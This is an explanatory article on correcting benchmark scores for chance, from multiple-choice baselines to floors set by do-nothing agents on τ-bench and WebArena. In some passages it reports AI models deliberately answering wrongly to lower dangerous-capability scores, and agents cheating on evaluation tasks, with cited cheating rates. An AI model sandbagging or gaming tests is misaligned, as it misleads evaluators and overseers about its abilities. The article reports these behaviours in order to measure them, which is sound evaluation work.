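*MuseBench*'s single-answer questions have between four and eight options. *MuseBench* applies the formula to each question and then averages. A right answer scores 1. A wrong answer scores (0 − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k), which simplifies to −1/(k − 1):

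| Options | Score for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 2 | −1.00 |
| 4 | −0.33 |
| 8 | −0.14 |
| 10 | −0.11 |

Random guessing averaged 0.02 on *MuseBench*'s scale, where 100 is perfect, so the method does put chance at zero. Frary describes the same procedure for school tests and notes that it was impractical before computers.

The alternative is to average the baselines first and correct the overall success rate once. The results can differ a good deal. Suppose a test has 50 two-option and 50 ten-option questions, and agents X and Y each get 60 right:

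| Agent | Two-option questions right | Ten-option questions right | Corrected once | Corrected per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | 20 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Y | 20 | 40 | 0.43 | 0.29 |

Y did better on the questions that are hard to guess, yet per-question correction puts it well behind. Y loses 30 points for its 30 errors on two-option questions, more than it earned for its 20 right answers there. Under the know-or-guess model, Y's result on those questions can only be bad luck. If something else is responsible, such as a habit of answering "yes", the penalty is misleading.

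Two-option questions also add the most noise. A blind guess on one moves the total up or down by one point, and its variance is nine times that of a blind guess on a ten-option question. Per-question correction is still the better default because it estimates how many answers the agent knew, but an evaluator should also publish the success rate for each number of options. Readers need those rates to see why Y came second.

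### Questions with several right answers

*MuseBench* also has select-all-that-apply questions with two to four right options. An answer succeeds only if it contains every right option and no wrong one. With k options there are 2^k − 1 ways to choose at least one, so a guesser who picks one of these combinations at random has a 1 in 15 chance of succeeding with four options and a 1 in 255 chance with eight. Telling the agent how many options are right makes guessing easier. If exactly three of eight are right, for example, only 56 combinations remain.

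Random guessing got 6.04% of these questions exactly right, and *MuseBench* does not correct its exact-match scores for chance. The correction would make little difference for strong models. It would lower the top score among models given video and a transcript from 46.9% to 43.5%.

Guessing matters more when the score gives partial credit. F1, a common choice, combines precision (the share of selected options that are right) and recall (the share of right options selected). On questions about games, the video model LongVU found 91.7% of the right options and had an F1 of 67.6%, but got only 1.7% of the questions exactly right. Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower F1, 59.6%, but got 18.4% exactly right. An agent that selects every option has perfect recall, and if half the options are right, its F1 is 67%. The baseline for F1 should therefore be at least the score from selecting every option.

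### Answer frequencies and the agent's own habits

On some tests the options are categories that recur from question to question, and some are right more often than others. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, tested whether models can name a speaker's emotion from the words, the sound or both. They published three baselines alongside the success rates: picking each emotion equally often, always naming the most common emotion, and naming emotions at random but as often as the model itself did. The last is Cohen's definition of chance. Applying the kappa formula to their figures gives very different scores, shown here with each baseline in parentheses:

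| Model and material | Success rate | Equal picks | Model's own habits | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, emotionless transcripts | 96.6% | 0.96 (12.5%) | 0.00 (96.6%) | undefined (100%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, words and tone in conflict | 42.6% | 0.36 (10.0%) | 0.25 (23.3%) | 0.06 (39.0%) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, laughs and sighs | 22.7% | 0.12 (12.5%) | 0.13 (11.4%) | −0.15 (32.6%) |

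In the top row, every right answer is "neutral". Gemini gave that answer 96.6% of the time, yet its kappa is 0. A model that understood every transcript would get the same result as one that always answered "neutral", so Gemini's kappa doesn't prove that it can't recognise a neutral sentence.

In the bottom row, Qwen beats random guessing but would have scored higher by always choosing the most common emotion. However, it could not have determined which emotion was most common unless the test resembled its training data. The most-common-answer baseline is a useful minimum standard, because a system that doesn't beat it has little practical value on that data, but it is a poor estimate of how many answers the model got by luck.

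Moss (2023), in *Measuring Agreement Using Guessing Models and Knowledge Coefficients*, shows which baseline goes with which kind of guessing. For an agent scored against a perfect key, Moss's model reduces to

P(A) = s + (1 − s) Σ qᵢtᵢ

where s is the share of answers the agent knows, qᵢ is how often it guesses answer i when it doesn't know, and tᵢ is how often i is right. Solving for s gives the kappa formula with P(E) = Σ qᵢtᵢ. If the agent guesses evenly, this baseline is 1/k. If its guesses follow the frequencies in the key, the baseline is the one behind Cohen's kappa. Cohen's formula uses all of the agent's answers, including the ones it knew, so it gives the right baseline only when the guesses have the same distribution as the key. In Moss's simulations of agreement between judges, the coefficient with the 1/k baseline usually estimated knowledge best.

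On ordinary tests, the evaluator can make most of this irrelevant by shuffling the options. If each position is correct equally often, Σ qᵢtᵢ equals 1/k no matter how often the agent picks each position. This matters because models do favor some positions. On *MuseBench* questions with at least five options, 28 models chose option A 30.9% of the time, although it was correct only 15.9% of the time.

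Shuffling the options doesn't help if the wording of an answer suggests that it is correct. In MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the same drugs and organs keep coming up as answers. Mantha (2026), in *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, built a baseline that ignores the question and picks whichever option was most often right in the training data. It got 28.1% of 3,842 held-out questions right, compared with 25.0% expected by chance. Mantha's best system got 46.0% right, and its chance-corrected score falls from 0.28 to 0.25 when this baseline replaces the 25.0%.

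### How much the options give away

More capable question-blind systems find more clues. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. On MMMU-Pro, whose questions are about images, the classifier saw neither the image nor the question. The last two columns below show what a success rate of 60% would be worth with each baseline:

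| Benchmark | Random picking | Question-blind score | 60% corrected for random picking | 60% corrected for question-blind score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA (answer frequencies) | 25% | 28% | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| SuperGPQA (classifier) | 10% | 34% | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| MMLU-Pro (classifier) | 10% | 41% | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| MMMU-Pro (classifier) | 10% | 51% | 0.56 | 0.18 |

MMLU-Pro shows how 1/k can mislead. It expanded the questions in an older benchmark, MMLU, from four options to ten, using wrong answers written by GPT-4 Turbo. The classifier did significantly better on the ten options than on the original four, so the extra options made the correct answers easier to spot without the question, even though the nominal chance baseline fell from 25% to 10%.

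A question-blind score also depends on how hard someone tries to raise it. Qwen3-4B scored 41% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone after fine-tuning, but only 23% when the researchers prompted it without fine-tuning. They also cite an earlier study that reached up to 70% on HellaSwag, an older benchmark, by prompting without the question. With 70% as the baseline, an agent that scores 60% on HellaSwag has a kappa of −0.33. A test therefore has no fixed question-blind baseline, because each score comes from a particular system and a better system may later raise it.

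### Whether to subtract the question-blind score

Random guessing on a four-option test scores 25% on average, but a system that doesn't read the questions might score 40%. An agent that scores 60% has a kappa of 0.47 with the 25% baseline and 0.33 with the 40% baseline. The argument for using the higher baseline is that points a system can earn without reading the questions are not evidence that an agent can answer them.

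The score a model gets without seeing the question can partly reflect the knowledge the test is meant to measure. A doctor shown four statements about a drug, for example, may recognize that three are false without knowing the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that language models score well above chance on options alone, and that their reasoning often uses the same strategies when they do see the question. Some of these strategies exploit careless test-writing, but others require knowing the subject, so subtracting the whole question-blind score treats some of that knowledge as luck.

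Subtracting the baseline also assumes that the questions a system can answer from the options alone are no easier than the others. Suppose a system can answer 40 of 100 questions this way, and the agent gets those 40 right plus 20 of the remaining 60. The agent's corrected score is 0.33, which is its success rate on those 60 questions. But if the agent would have known the other 40 answers without clues from the options, it knew 60 of the 100 answers.

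*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, provides some evidence that answering without seeing the question is different from exploiting a flaw in it. Models did much better on questions that they could also answer from the options alone than on other questions. But their accuracy was if anything slightly lower on questions that the toolkit flagged as containing shortcuts. Subtracting the question-blind score would penalise both blind answering and exploiting flaws.

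An evaluator could instead remove the questions that blind systems answer correctly. *BenchMarker* uses a majority vote of three strong models because a single model's results are noisy. But if three models guessed independently at random, at least two would be right on 16% of four-option questions, so the evaluator would remove good questions along with the flawed ones.

The best compromise is to use 1/k as the baseline for the main score and publish the question-blind score next to it, naming the system that produced it. The 1/k baseline is the same for everyone and doesn't change when someone trains a better classifier. A large gap between the two is a reason to repair the test or replace it with one that asks for written answers. Another easy check is Mantha's control, which pairs each question with another question's options. In Mantha's test, accuracy fell to chance, which shows that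 the system had relied on the question when it succeeded earlier.

### Repeated attempts

Some evaluations give the agent several tries at each question and count a success if any try is right. For n independent random guesses among k options, the chance baseline rises to 1 − (1 − 1/k)^n. With ten guesses, the baseline is 94% for questions with four options and 65% for questions with ten options.

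Random guessing succeeds on about 94% of four-option questions within ten tries, so an agent that succeeds on 97% has a kappa of about 0.47, the same as one that gets 60% on a single try. Kappa is also sensitive to small changes in the raw score here, because only about 6% of the scale lies above chance. A change of one percentage point in the raw score moves kappa by 0.18.

A real agent's ten guesses aren't independent. An agent that gives the same wrong answer every time gains nothing from extra tries, so the formula overestimates its chance of guessing correctly. An agent that never repeats an answer is certain to succeed by the fourth try on a four-option question. On multiple-choice tests it is better to average the success rate over the ten tries, which keeps the baseline at 25%, as does taking the agent's most frequent answer. If the evaluator measures reliability by requiring all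 ten tries to be right, random guessing succeeds about once in a million.

### Abstention and penalties for wrong answers

Evaluators of language models have recently returned to penalties for wrong answers, mainly to get models to admit when they don't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that tests reward guessing when they give no credit for "I don't know". It proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and giving 0 for abstaining. With t = 1/k, the deduction is 1/(k − 1), the same as the examiners' penalty.

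The intended thresholds are higher. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and a random guess on a four-option question loses 6.5 points on average. The penalty reflects how much harm a false answer does, not how often guesses succeed, so random guessing no longer averages zero and the score is not chance-corrected.

If agents may abstain, the examiners' formula still gives random choice a score of zero. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* repeated its options-only test on MMLU with "I don't know" as an extra choice. An agent that picks at random among the four real options and "I don't know" gets 20% right and 60% wrong and abstains on 20%, so its corrected score is 0.20 − 0.60/3 = 0. Kappa with a baseline of 25% would count the abstentions as errors and give −0.07.

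But the formula can't make scores comparable between agents that differ in their willingness to guess. Suppose two agents each know 40 of 100 answers and can narrow the other 60 questions down to two of four options. One always answers and gets 70 right and 30 wrong, for a corrected score of 0.60. The other abstains unless it is sure and scores 0.40. The gap comes entirely from the difference in their willingness to guess. To compare ability, the evaluator should require an answer to every question. A separate run with abstention allowed can show how often each agent answers and how often those answers are right.

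### Scores below chance

A negative kappa can be ordinary noise. On 100 four-option questions, random guessing averages 25% with a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points, so a score of 20% (a kappa of −0.07) is unremarkable. Random guessing would score 5% or lower less than once in a million tests, so if an agent scores that low, something other than chance must be causing it to choose wrong answers.

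False beliefs can cause below-chance scores. *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing* (1980) proves that a misinformed test-taker always has a lower expected score than a completely ignorant one. Misleading options can also push a model's score below chance. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), some models scored below chance when they saw only the options, because features of the options led them to wrong answers. This happened mostly on tests that were originally open-ended and had options added later. Adding "none of the above" brought both above-chance and below-chance scores closer to chance.

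A model can also score very low by not following the answer format. The video model Video-XL-2 scored 29.9 out of 100 on *MuseBench*'s single-answer questions after correction, but got only 0.11% of the select-all questions exactly right, compared with 6.04% for random guessing. A model that picks only one option per question would get none of the select-all questions exactly right, since each has at least two right answers.

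A negative score can be a finding in its own right. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked models to produce something and then judge whether it met the original request. When the request was for an example that does not fit a given concept, Mistral Large's chance-corrected agreement with itself was −0.44 (standard error 0.18). With a baseline of one half, this corresponds to agreement only 28% of the time, as the model usually judged that its own counterexamples did fit the concept.

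An agent might also answer wrongly on purpose. It would need to know the right answers to avoid them consistently, so a score far below chance can be evidence of ability. This matters most in tests of dangerous capabilities, where a developer or the model itself may have an incentive to produce a low score.

One such test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), released in 2024, uses four-option questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as a stand-in for knowledge that could help an attacker. Researchers also use it to check methods for removing such knowledge from a model. Complete removal should lower the score to about 25%. Suppose a method lowers a model's score from 60% to 35%. With a baseline of 25%, kappa falls from 0.47 to 0.13, so some knowledge seems to remain. But if a system that sees only the answer options also scores 35%, clues in the options could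 explain all of the model's remaining score above 25%.

Refusals can make a model look less knowledgeable than it is. A model that refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 24 of the other 60 right has a success rate of 24%, which looks like ignorance. On the questions it answered, its success rate was 40% and its kappa was 0.20. In this setting, 1/k is the safer baseline for the main score because a higher one can hide real knowledge. The ability to rule out three false statements about a pathogen is part of the knowledge the test is meant to detect.

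## Choosing the baseline for agentic tasks

A guesser has a known chance of answering each multiple-choice question correctly. An agent that has to repair a program or change a booking has no list of answers to pick from, so guessing almost never succeeds. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) simulates 35 online services, such as email and payment systems, for agents to use. Agents can choose from a median of 148.5 tools per task, and the reference solutions take a median of 17 tool calls. If only one sequence of 17 calls from 148 tools solved a task, an agent choosing tools at random would find it about once in 10³⁷ tries, and it would still have to fill in every name, date and amount. P(E) is therefore effectively zero, and kappa equals the success rate.

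An agent can pass a task without the ability being tested. On an impossible task, the right response may be to leave everything unchanged, so an agent can pass by doing nothing. Weak tests accept wrong programs. A scorer that searches the reply for a key phrase will accept a reply that contains the phrase by accident or lists every possible answer.

The evaluator has to measure how often these weaknesses let an agent succeed without the ability being tested, because no formula like 1/k predicts it. This is done by running trivial agents, which are programs too simple to have that ability. A trivial agent's success rate is a floor for the benchmark, and on some well-known benchmarks it is far above zero.

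### The τ-bench airline tasks

The airline part of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, has 50 tasks in which the agent handles customer service for an airline. The agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy, and can read and change a database of bookings. After the conversation, the scorer checks whether the database is in the correct state and, on some tasks, whether the agent's replies contain a required piece of text (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*).

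In one task, a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket, see that it is non-refundable and refuse the request. The correct final database is therefore the same as the initial one, and the answer key requires no text, so an agent passes even if it stops immediately without looking anything up or replying.

Zhu and colleagues found that a do-nothing agent passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6% of its retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model when τ-bench came out, passed 35% of the airline tasks, three percentage points less than the do-nothing agent.

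A second trivial agent, which outputs all the data, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. The extra passes came on tasks whose required text was taken straight from the database or was as short as "4". The scorer checks whether that text appears anywhere in the replies and ignores any text around it.

Repeated attempts change a random guesser's score but not the do-nothing agent's. The do-nothing agent behaves the same way every time, so it scores 38% whether one success in several tries is enough or every try has to succeed. When every try has to succeed, a real agent's score usually falls as the number of tries increases, which makes the do-nothing agent look better by comparison.

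With a 35% success rate, the GPT-4o agent could have passed anywhere from none to 56% of the 31 tasks that call for action, which a do-nothing agent fails. It passed 17.5 tasks on average, and the rate doesn't show how many of those were among the other 19. On those 19, an agent that finishes the conversation can fail only by changing the database when it should have left it alone, for example by paying a refund that the policy forbids. The success rate counts such a mistake the same as failing to complete a booking.

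### What has changed since

Researchers at Princeton University, who run a public leaderboard of agents, have removed flawed tasks from the airline set. According to their page *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems in their grading or specification, and *τ-bench (airline, clean)* describes the 26 that remain. The listed reasons for excluding a task include wrong passenger details in the answer key, keys that contradict the airline's policy, ambiguous descriptions, and past dates that make the request impossible, but not that an agent can pass by doing nothing.

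After the clean-up, the floor is therefore uncertain: a do-nothing agent could pass between 0% and 73% of the 26 tasks, depending on how many of the 19 survived. Correcting a key can also raise the floor. Some of the faulty keys required the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids cancelling. The corrected keys would require an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing would start to pass. Anyone who repairs a benchmark therefore has to rerun the trivial agents afterwards.

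According to *TAU-bench Airline*, the Princeton team removed one set of results from the leaderboard in December 2025 because the agent's worked examples included tasks from the test. The team has since paused updates. The original tasks are still in use, and *Trajectory2Gym* (October 2026), a study on training agents to use tools, reports results on all 50.

τ²-bench keeps the design that produced the floor. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), which compares ways of scoring runs on it, notes that refusing the request is the correct response in many of its tasks. In the airline and retail parts, according to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), a run passes if the database ends up correct and the agent has told the customer all the essential information. The second condition stops a silent agent wherever the key lists something to tell. A refusal task with nothing on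 that list would still let it through, so users of τ²-bench need to measure the floor for themselves.

### Floors on other benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues also examined WebArena, in which agents carry out requests on copies of real websites. Some of its tasks have no valid answer, and their answer key is "N/A". The language model that grades replies marks an empty reply to these tasks correct, so an agent that does nothing passes 4.4% of WebArena's tasks. The grader can also pass wrong answers on other tasks. One task asked how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport. The answer key was 63 minutes, but the grader accepted an agent's answer of 45 minutes plus 8.

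*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that τ-bench's own scorer passed an empty run on 5 of the 115 retail tasks. That rate of 4.3% is slightly below the 6% that Zhu and colleagues found. The scorer was working as designed, and when the researchers corrupted one database change in a successful run, the score dropped from 1 to 0. The 4.3% floor came from answer keys that required no action.

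| Benchmark | Trivial agent | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | Does nothing | 38% |
| τ-bench, airline | Outputs all the data | 40% |
| τ-bench, retail | Does nothing | 4.3% to 6% |
| τ-bench, retail | Outputs all the data | 9.6% |
| WebArena | Does nothing | 4.4% |

*MultiVerse* is hard to pass by doing nothing. Every reference solution uses at least three different tools, and a run has to pass every check that applies to the task. One check compares the agent's final message with a reference response, so an agent that sends no message should fail even when the database needs no change.

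A trivial agent that acts at random can score higher than one that does nothing. *CogArena* (2026) tests agents on ten interactive psychology experiments, and also ran a script that presses a random valid key on every trial. The script always finished the experiment, which earned full marks on the first of three levels, and its composite score averaged 31.31. An agent that pressed nothing might never have finished. The benchmark's builders had already tightened, replaced or dropped four of the scored behavioural patterns because random key presses produced them too easily.

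A floor of zero doesn't prove that the scoring is sound, because trivial agents expose only the weaknesses they trigger. SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix real bugs in open-source software, has tests that miss some wrong fixes. For a bug involving missing values in two lists of numbers, the test covered only lists with values missing in the same places, so it accepted a fix that fails when a value is missing from just one list. Zhu and colleagues report that wrong fixes can pass on about 5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked version. An agent has to write nearly correct code to benefit, so a do-nothing agent would not reveal the problem.

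KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast code for graphics chips, has a similar weakness. Its scorer runs each program on random numbers and compares the output with that of a correct program. The function relu(x − 2), for example, returns 0 for every input below 2 and x − 2 otherwise, so if all the random inputs are below 2, a program that always returns 0 will pass. Zhu and colleagues had a language model write extra test cases, checked them by hand and ran them on existing solutions. They concluded that the benchmark had overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

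MedAgentBench tests agents on simulated medical records. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) found that the software never changes any record, but its tool reports every requested change as successful, and the grader accepts that report as evidence. A do-nothing agent fails the tasks that require a change because it sends no request, but a real agent's success rate on them shows only how often it sent the right request.

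### What the checklist asks benchmark builders to report

Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the 43-item Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Some items concern task validity, meaning that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. A benchmark lacks task validity when a do-nothing agent passes an impossible airline task. Other items concern outcome validity, meaning that a pass shows the agent completed the task. A benchmark lacks outcome validity when a wrong bug fix passes. The remaining 13 items cover reporting.

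Several items deal directly with floors. Builders should make sure that an agent can't pass by listing all possible answers, that the correct answers are too complex to guess, and that trivial changes to a database don't produce the required state. Where a flaw is unavoidable, they should estimate its effect on the scores and explain how to interpret them. Under the last reporting item, they should also report the results of trivial agents, such as one that does nothing.

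Of the ten popular benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, met that last request, because its builders had reported how a search engine performed. Compliance may be improving. Yang and colleagues scored six benchmarks on the checklist, and their own did best, meeting 28 of the 33 items that applied to it.

Reporting a do-nothing agent's score is informative mainly when inaction could plausibly pass. Zhu and colleagues rewrote the documentation of BIRD, a test of turning questions into database queries, to illustrate good reporting. In their version, a do-nothing agent scores 0%, "confirming the rigor of our evaluation implementation". That claim is too generous because an empty reply cannot match the result of a query, so the 0% was almost guaranteed. In the same example, they put the share of incorrect answer keys at 11.65%.

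### Whether the kappa formula can repair a floor

An evaluator who finds a floor of 38% could use it as P(E) in the kappa formula. The GPT-4o agent's 35% would become (0.35 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = −0.05, and the do-nothing agent's 38% would become 0. Every agent gets the same baseline, so the correction doesn't change their order and can't fix a misleading ranking.

A hypothetical agent shows what goes wrong. Suppose it takes a test of 50 tasks, of which a do-nothing agent passes 19. It passes 15 of those 19 and 10 of the other 31. There are three ways to score it:

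- The raw success rate is 25/50 = 50%.
- The kappa formula gives (0.50 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.19, or 19%.
- The success rate on the 31 tasks that inaction does not pass is 10/31 = 32%.

The formula treats luck as spread evenly over all the tasks. On the know-or-guess reading, a kappa of 0.19 means that the agent could do 9.7 of the 50 tasks and passed 38% of the remaining 40.3 by luck, which adds 15.3 and makes 25. This is reasonable for a multiple-choice test, where the agent might guess correctly on any question it doesn't know, and nobody can tell which correct answers were guesses. Here, however, the evaluator knows that an agent that does nothing always passes the same 19 tasks and fails the other 31.

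The size of the error follows from the algebra. If an agent passes a of the 19 tasks and b of the 31, then

kappa = ((a + b)/50 − 19/50) / (31/50)

= (a + b − 19)/31

= b/31 − (19 − a)/31

The first term is the success rate on the 31 tasks. The second is a deduction for each failure on the other 19 tasks. In the example, the deduction is 4/31, or 13 percentage points, which lowers the result from 32% to 19%. The formula gives the success rate on the 31 tasks only if the agent passes all of the other 19.

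Agents with the same kappa can therefore differ widely on the tasks that call for action:

| Agent | Passes among the 19 | Passes among the 31 | Raw score | Kappa | Score on the 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 19 | 0 | 38% | 0.00 | 0% |
| Cautious | 19 | 6 | 50% | 0.19 | 19% |
| The example | 15 | 10 | 50% | 0.19 | 32% |
| Hasty | 5 | 20 | 50% | 0.19 | 65% |

The hasty agent completes more than three times as many of the 31 tasks as the cautious one, but it also makes 14 changes it should not have made. Both agents have a kappa of 0.19, and no later analysis can recover these two facts without the results for each task.

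The rewritten BIRD report contains a related mistake. To allow for incorrect keys, Zhu and colleagues estimate an agent's true success rate as e + (1 − 2e)p, where e is the share of incorrect keys and p is the measured success rate. This assumes that an incorrect key reverses the result, so that wrong answers pass and right answers fail. With e at 0.1165, the do-nothing agent that scored 0% would have a true success rate of 11.65%. The weakest model in their table goes from 6.3% to between 14.6% and 18.4%. In practice, a wrong answer seldom matches an incorrect key, so incorrect keys mostly lower the scores of agents that answer well. Finding and fixing the incorrect keys requires no assumption about where the errors fall.

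Using kappa also means assuming that a perfect agent would score 100%. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section of OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, no longer worked because websites had changed. If no agent can pass those 13, the highest possible score on that section is 72%. Checking for faults that lower the highest possible score doesn't reveal faults that let agents pass without doing the task. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), for example, audits 150 runs that benchmarks had marked as failures, which can uncover successes that the scorers missed but can't show how many of the recorded passes were undeserved.

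### Correct inaction as an ability

A benchmark builder could reply that the 19 tasks belong in the benchmark because airlines do get requests that their policies forbid, and an agent that grants them costs the airline money. Without these tasks, the benchmark would not test whether an agent can refrain from acting when it should, and the hasty agent in the table would look like the best of the four.

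Restraint is valuable, but that doesn't justify combining both kinds of task into one success rate. The do-nothing agent passes every refusal task without exercising any judgement. Reporting a separate score for each kind solves most of the problem. The example agent would get 79% for restraint and 32% for action, while the do-nothing agent would get 100% and 0%. Readers need to see both scores, because an agent that never acts can get a perfect score for restraint. Averaging the two would bring the problem back, because the do-nothing agent would get 50%.

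A better design includes cases where doing nothing is wrong. For each customer with a non-refundable ticket, the builder could add one who makes the same request but has a refundable ticket, and count a success only if the agent handles both correctly. An agent that always refuses then scores 0, as does one that always issues a refund. An agent that knows how to issue a refund but tosses a coin for each customer to decide whether to do so would get both right 25% of the time. This chance baseline is the same for every pair, so the kappa formula corrects for it properly.

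The builder can also require the agent to tell the customer the specific reason for the refusal. A silent agent would then fail, and so would one that says "I can't help with that" to everyone.

*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), a study of when agents should act and when they should step back, describes controllers trained to choose an agent's next move on τ²-bench. The controllers chose to hand the customer to a human in all 6,771 decisions. To label the possible moves, the researchers had forced each one in turn and let the conversation run for a fixed number of turns. The benchmark's scorer gives credit only if the agent or the customer has ended the conversation. A handoff ends it at once, so it was the only move that could score above zero. The researchers concluded that the result did not show whether the controllers could choose well.

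### Why cheating is not chance

Agents sometimes pass a task by breaking the rules of the test. These passes should not be subtracted as luck, because the chance baseline is a property of the test and is the same for every agent, while the amount of cheating depends on the agent.

*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网, lists Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%), at the high end of the range.

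A common baseline cannot correct for cheating when agents cheat at such different rates. Suppose two agents both score 60%, one honestly and the other by cheating in half its runs. Any baseline applied to both gives them the same corrected score. Subtracting each agent's own cheating rate would not work either, because an agent may cheat and still fail, and it might have passed some of the tasks it cheated on honestly.

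The rate also changes with the tasks, so a rate from one set of tests is a poor guide to the rate on another. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that five models attempted to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs in cybersecurity evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute.

Kappa is undefined if the baseline agent scores 100%. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could get this score on SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming jobs, without doing any of them, because the benchmark did not keep its tests out of the agent's reach. Using that score as the baseline would set P(E) to 1, so calculating kappa would require dividing by zero, even for agents that did the jobs honestly.

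Evaluators can look for cheating by examining the runs. UK AISI uses a language model to review everything an agent did in a run, and it treats the resulting counts of cheating as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. In *TensorBench* (2026), a programming benchmark, two models reviewed all 1,393 runs for signs that an agent had passed the tests without doing the work. For five of the seven agents, such signs appeared in at most 1.5% of the judged runs. They were more common for Qwen3 and Gemini 3.1, so those agents' pass rates of 22.1% and 31.7% are looser upper limits on what they completed. An evaluator can count passes obtained by cheating as failures, or close the loophole and run the tasks again.

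### A procedure for setting the baseline

1. Run several trivial agents through the same scorer as the real ones. They should include one that does nothing, one that refuses every request, one that outputs all the data it can reach and one that takes random valid actions. Repeat the random one, as the builders of *CogArena* did ten times per experiment, because a single run may be lucky or unlucky.

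2. List the tasks that each trivial agent passes, and publish the list along with the overall rates. A floor of 38% could mean that every task is somewhat easy to pass by luck or that 19 of 50 are free, and only the list shows which.

3. Repair those tasks or remove them. The builders of *HealthAgentBench* (2026), a set of medical tasks, send any task with an unintended shortcut back for redesign before it enters the benchmark. Repair can make a large difference: when Zhu and colleagues fixed CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, they reduced its overstatement of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. Tasks on which inaction is correct can stay if they have their own score or a matching task that calls for action. After any change, run the trivial agents again.

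4. Review the real agents' runs for cheating, and deal with it run by run.

5. Correct what remains for chance. If the trivial agents now pass nothing, P(E) is 0 and the success rate needs no correction, so the agent in the 50-task example scores 32% on the 31 tasks. If some luck is left and it is spread over all the tasks, as with a final choice between two options, use its measured rate as P(E) in the kappa formula.

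## Averaging corrected scores across tests and giving error bars

With a fixed chance baseline, the kappa formula is a straight line. Writing p for the success rate and c for P(E),

kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c) = p / (1 − c) − c / (1 − c)

The correction multiplies every agent's success rate on a test by the same number, 1/(1 − c), and then subtracts the same constant, so it cannot change the ranking on a single test. It can change the ranking when an evaluator averages scores across several tests, because the multiplier differs from test to test.

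### How the correction reweights tests

One extra percentage point of success adds 2 points of kappa (on a scale of 100) with two options, 1.33 with four, 1.11 with ten and 1 on a test that nobody can pass by guessing. In an average of corrected scores, a two-option test therefore counts 1.8 times as much as a ten-option test. That is enough to reverse the order of these two agents:

| Agent | Two options | Ten options | Raw average | Kappa, two options | Kappa, ten options | Corrected average |
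|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 50% | 65.0% | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Y | 70% | 65% | 67.5% | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.51 |

The correction doubles X's 10-point lead on the two-option test to 20 points but raises Y's 15-point lead on the ten-option test to only 16.7. Y would need an 18-point lead on the ten-option test to tie with X overall.

Only the division by 1 − c reweights the tests. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's Gopher model, subtracted the chance baseline on 62 multiple-choice tasks but did not divide. Subtraction lowers every model's average by the same amount, so it cannot change their ranking, and the paper reports that the broad pattern of results stayed the same.

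The argument for the extra weight assumes the know-or-guess model, under which X knows 20 more answers per 100 than Y on the two-option test, and Y knows about 17 more than X on the other. The corrected average counts each known answer equally. The raw average undercounts known answers on the two-option test, because guessing halves the score gap that a difference in knowledge would otherwise produce. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) makes the related point that simple averages implicitly give more weight to tasks with more headroom. Scores above chance can spread over 90 points on a ten-option test but only 50 on a two-option test.

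When corrected scores are averaged, the weight on each test's raw score depends only on the answer format. A one-point difference in raw score on a two-option quiz counts twice as much as the same difference on a set of programming jobs with a baseline of zero, even if the agent will be used for programming. The justification for this weighting also weakens when agents have partial knowledge. An evaluator with reasons to value one test more should state the weights openly and apply them to the corrected scores. If the raw and corrected averages put different agents first, readers need to see the scores for each test.

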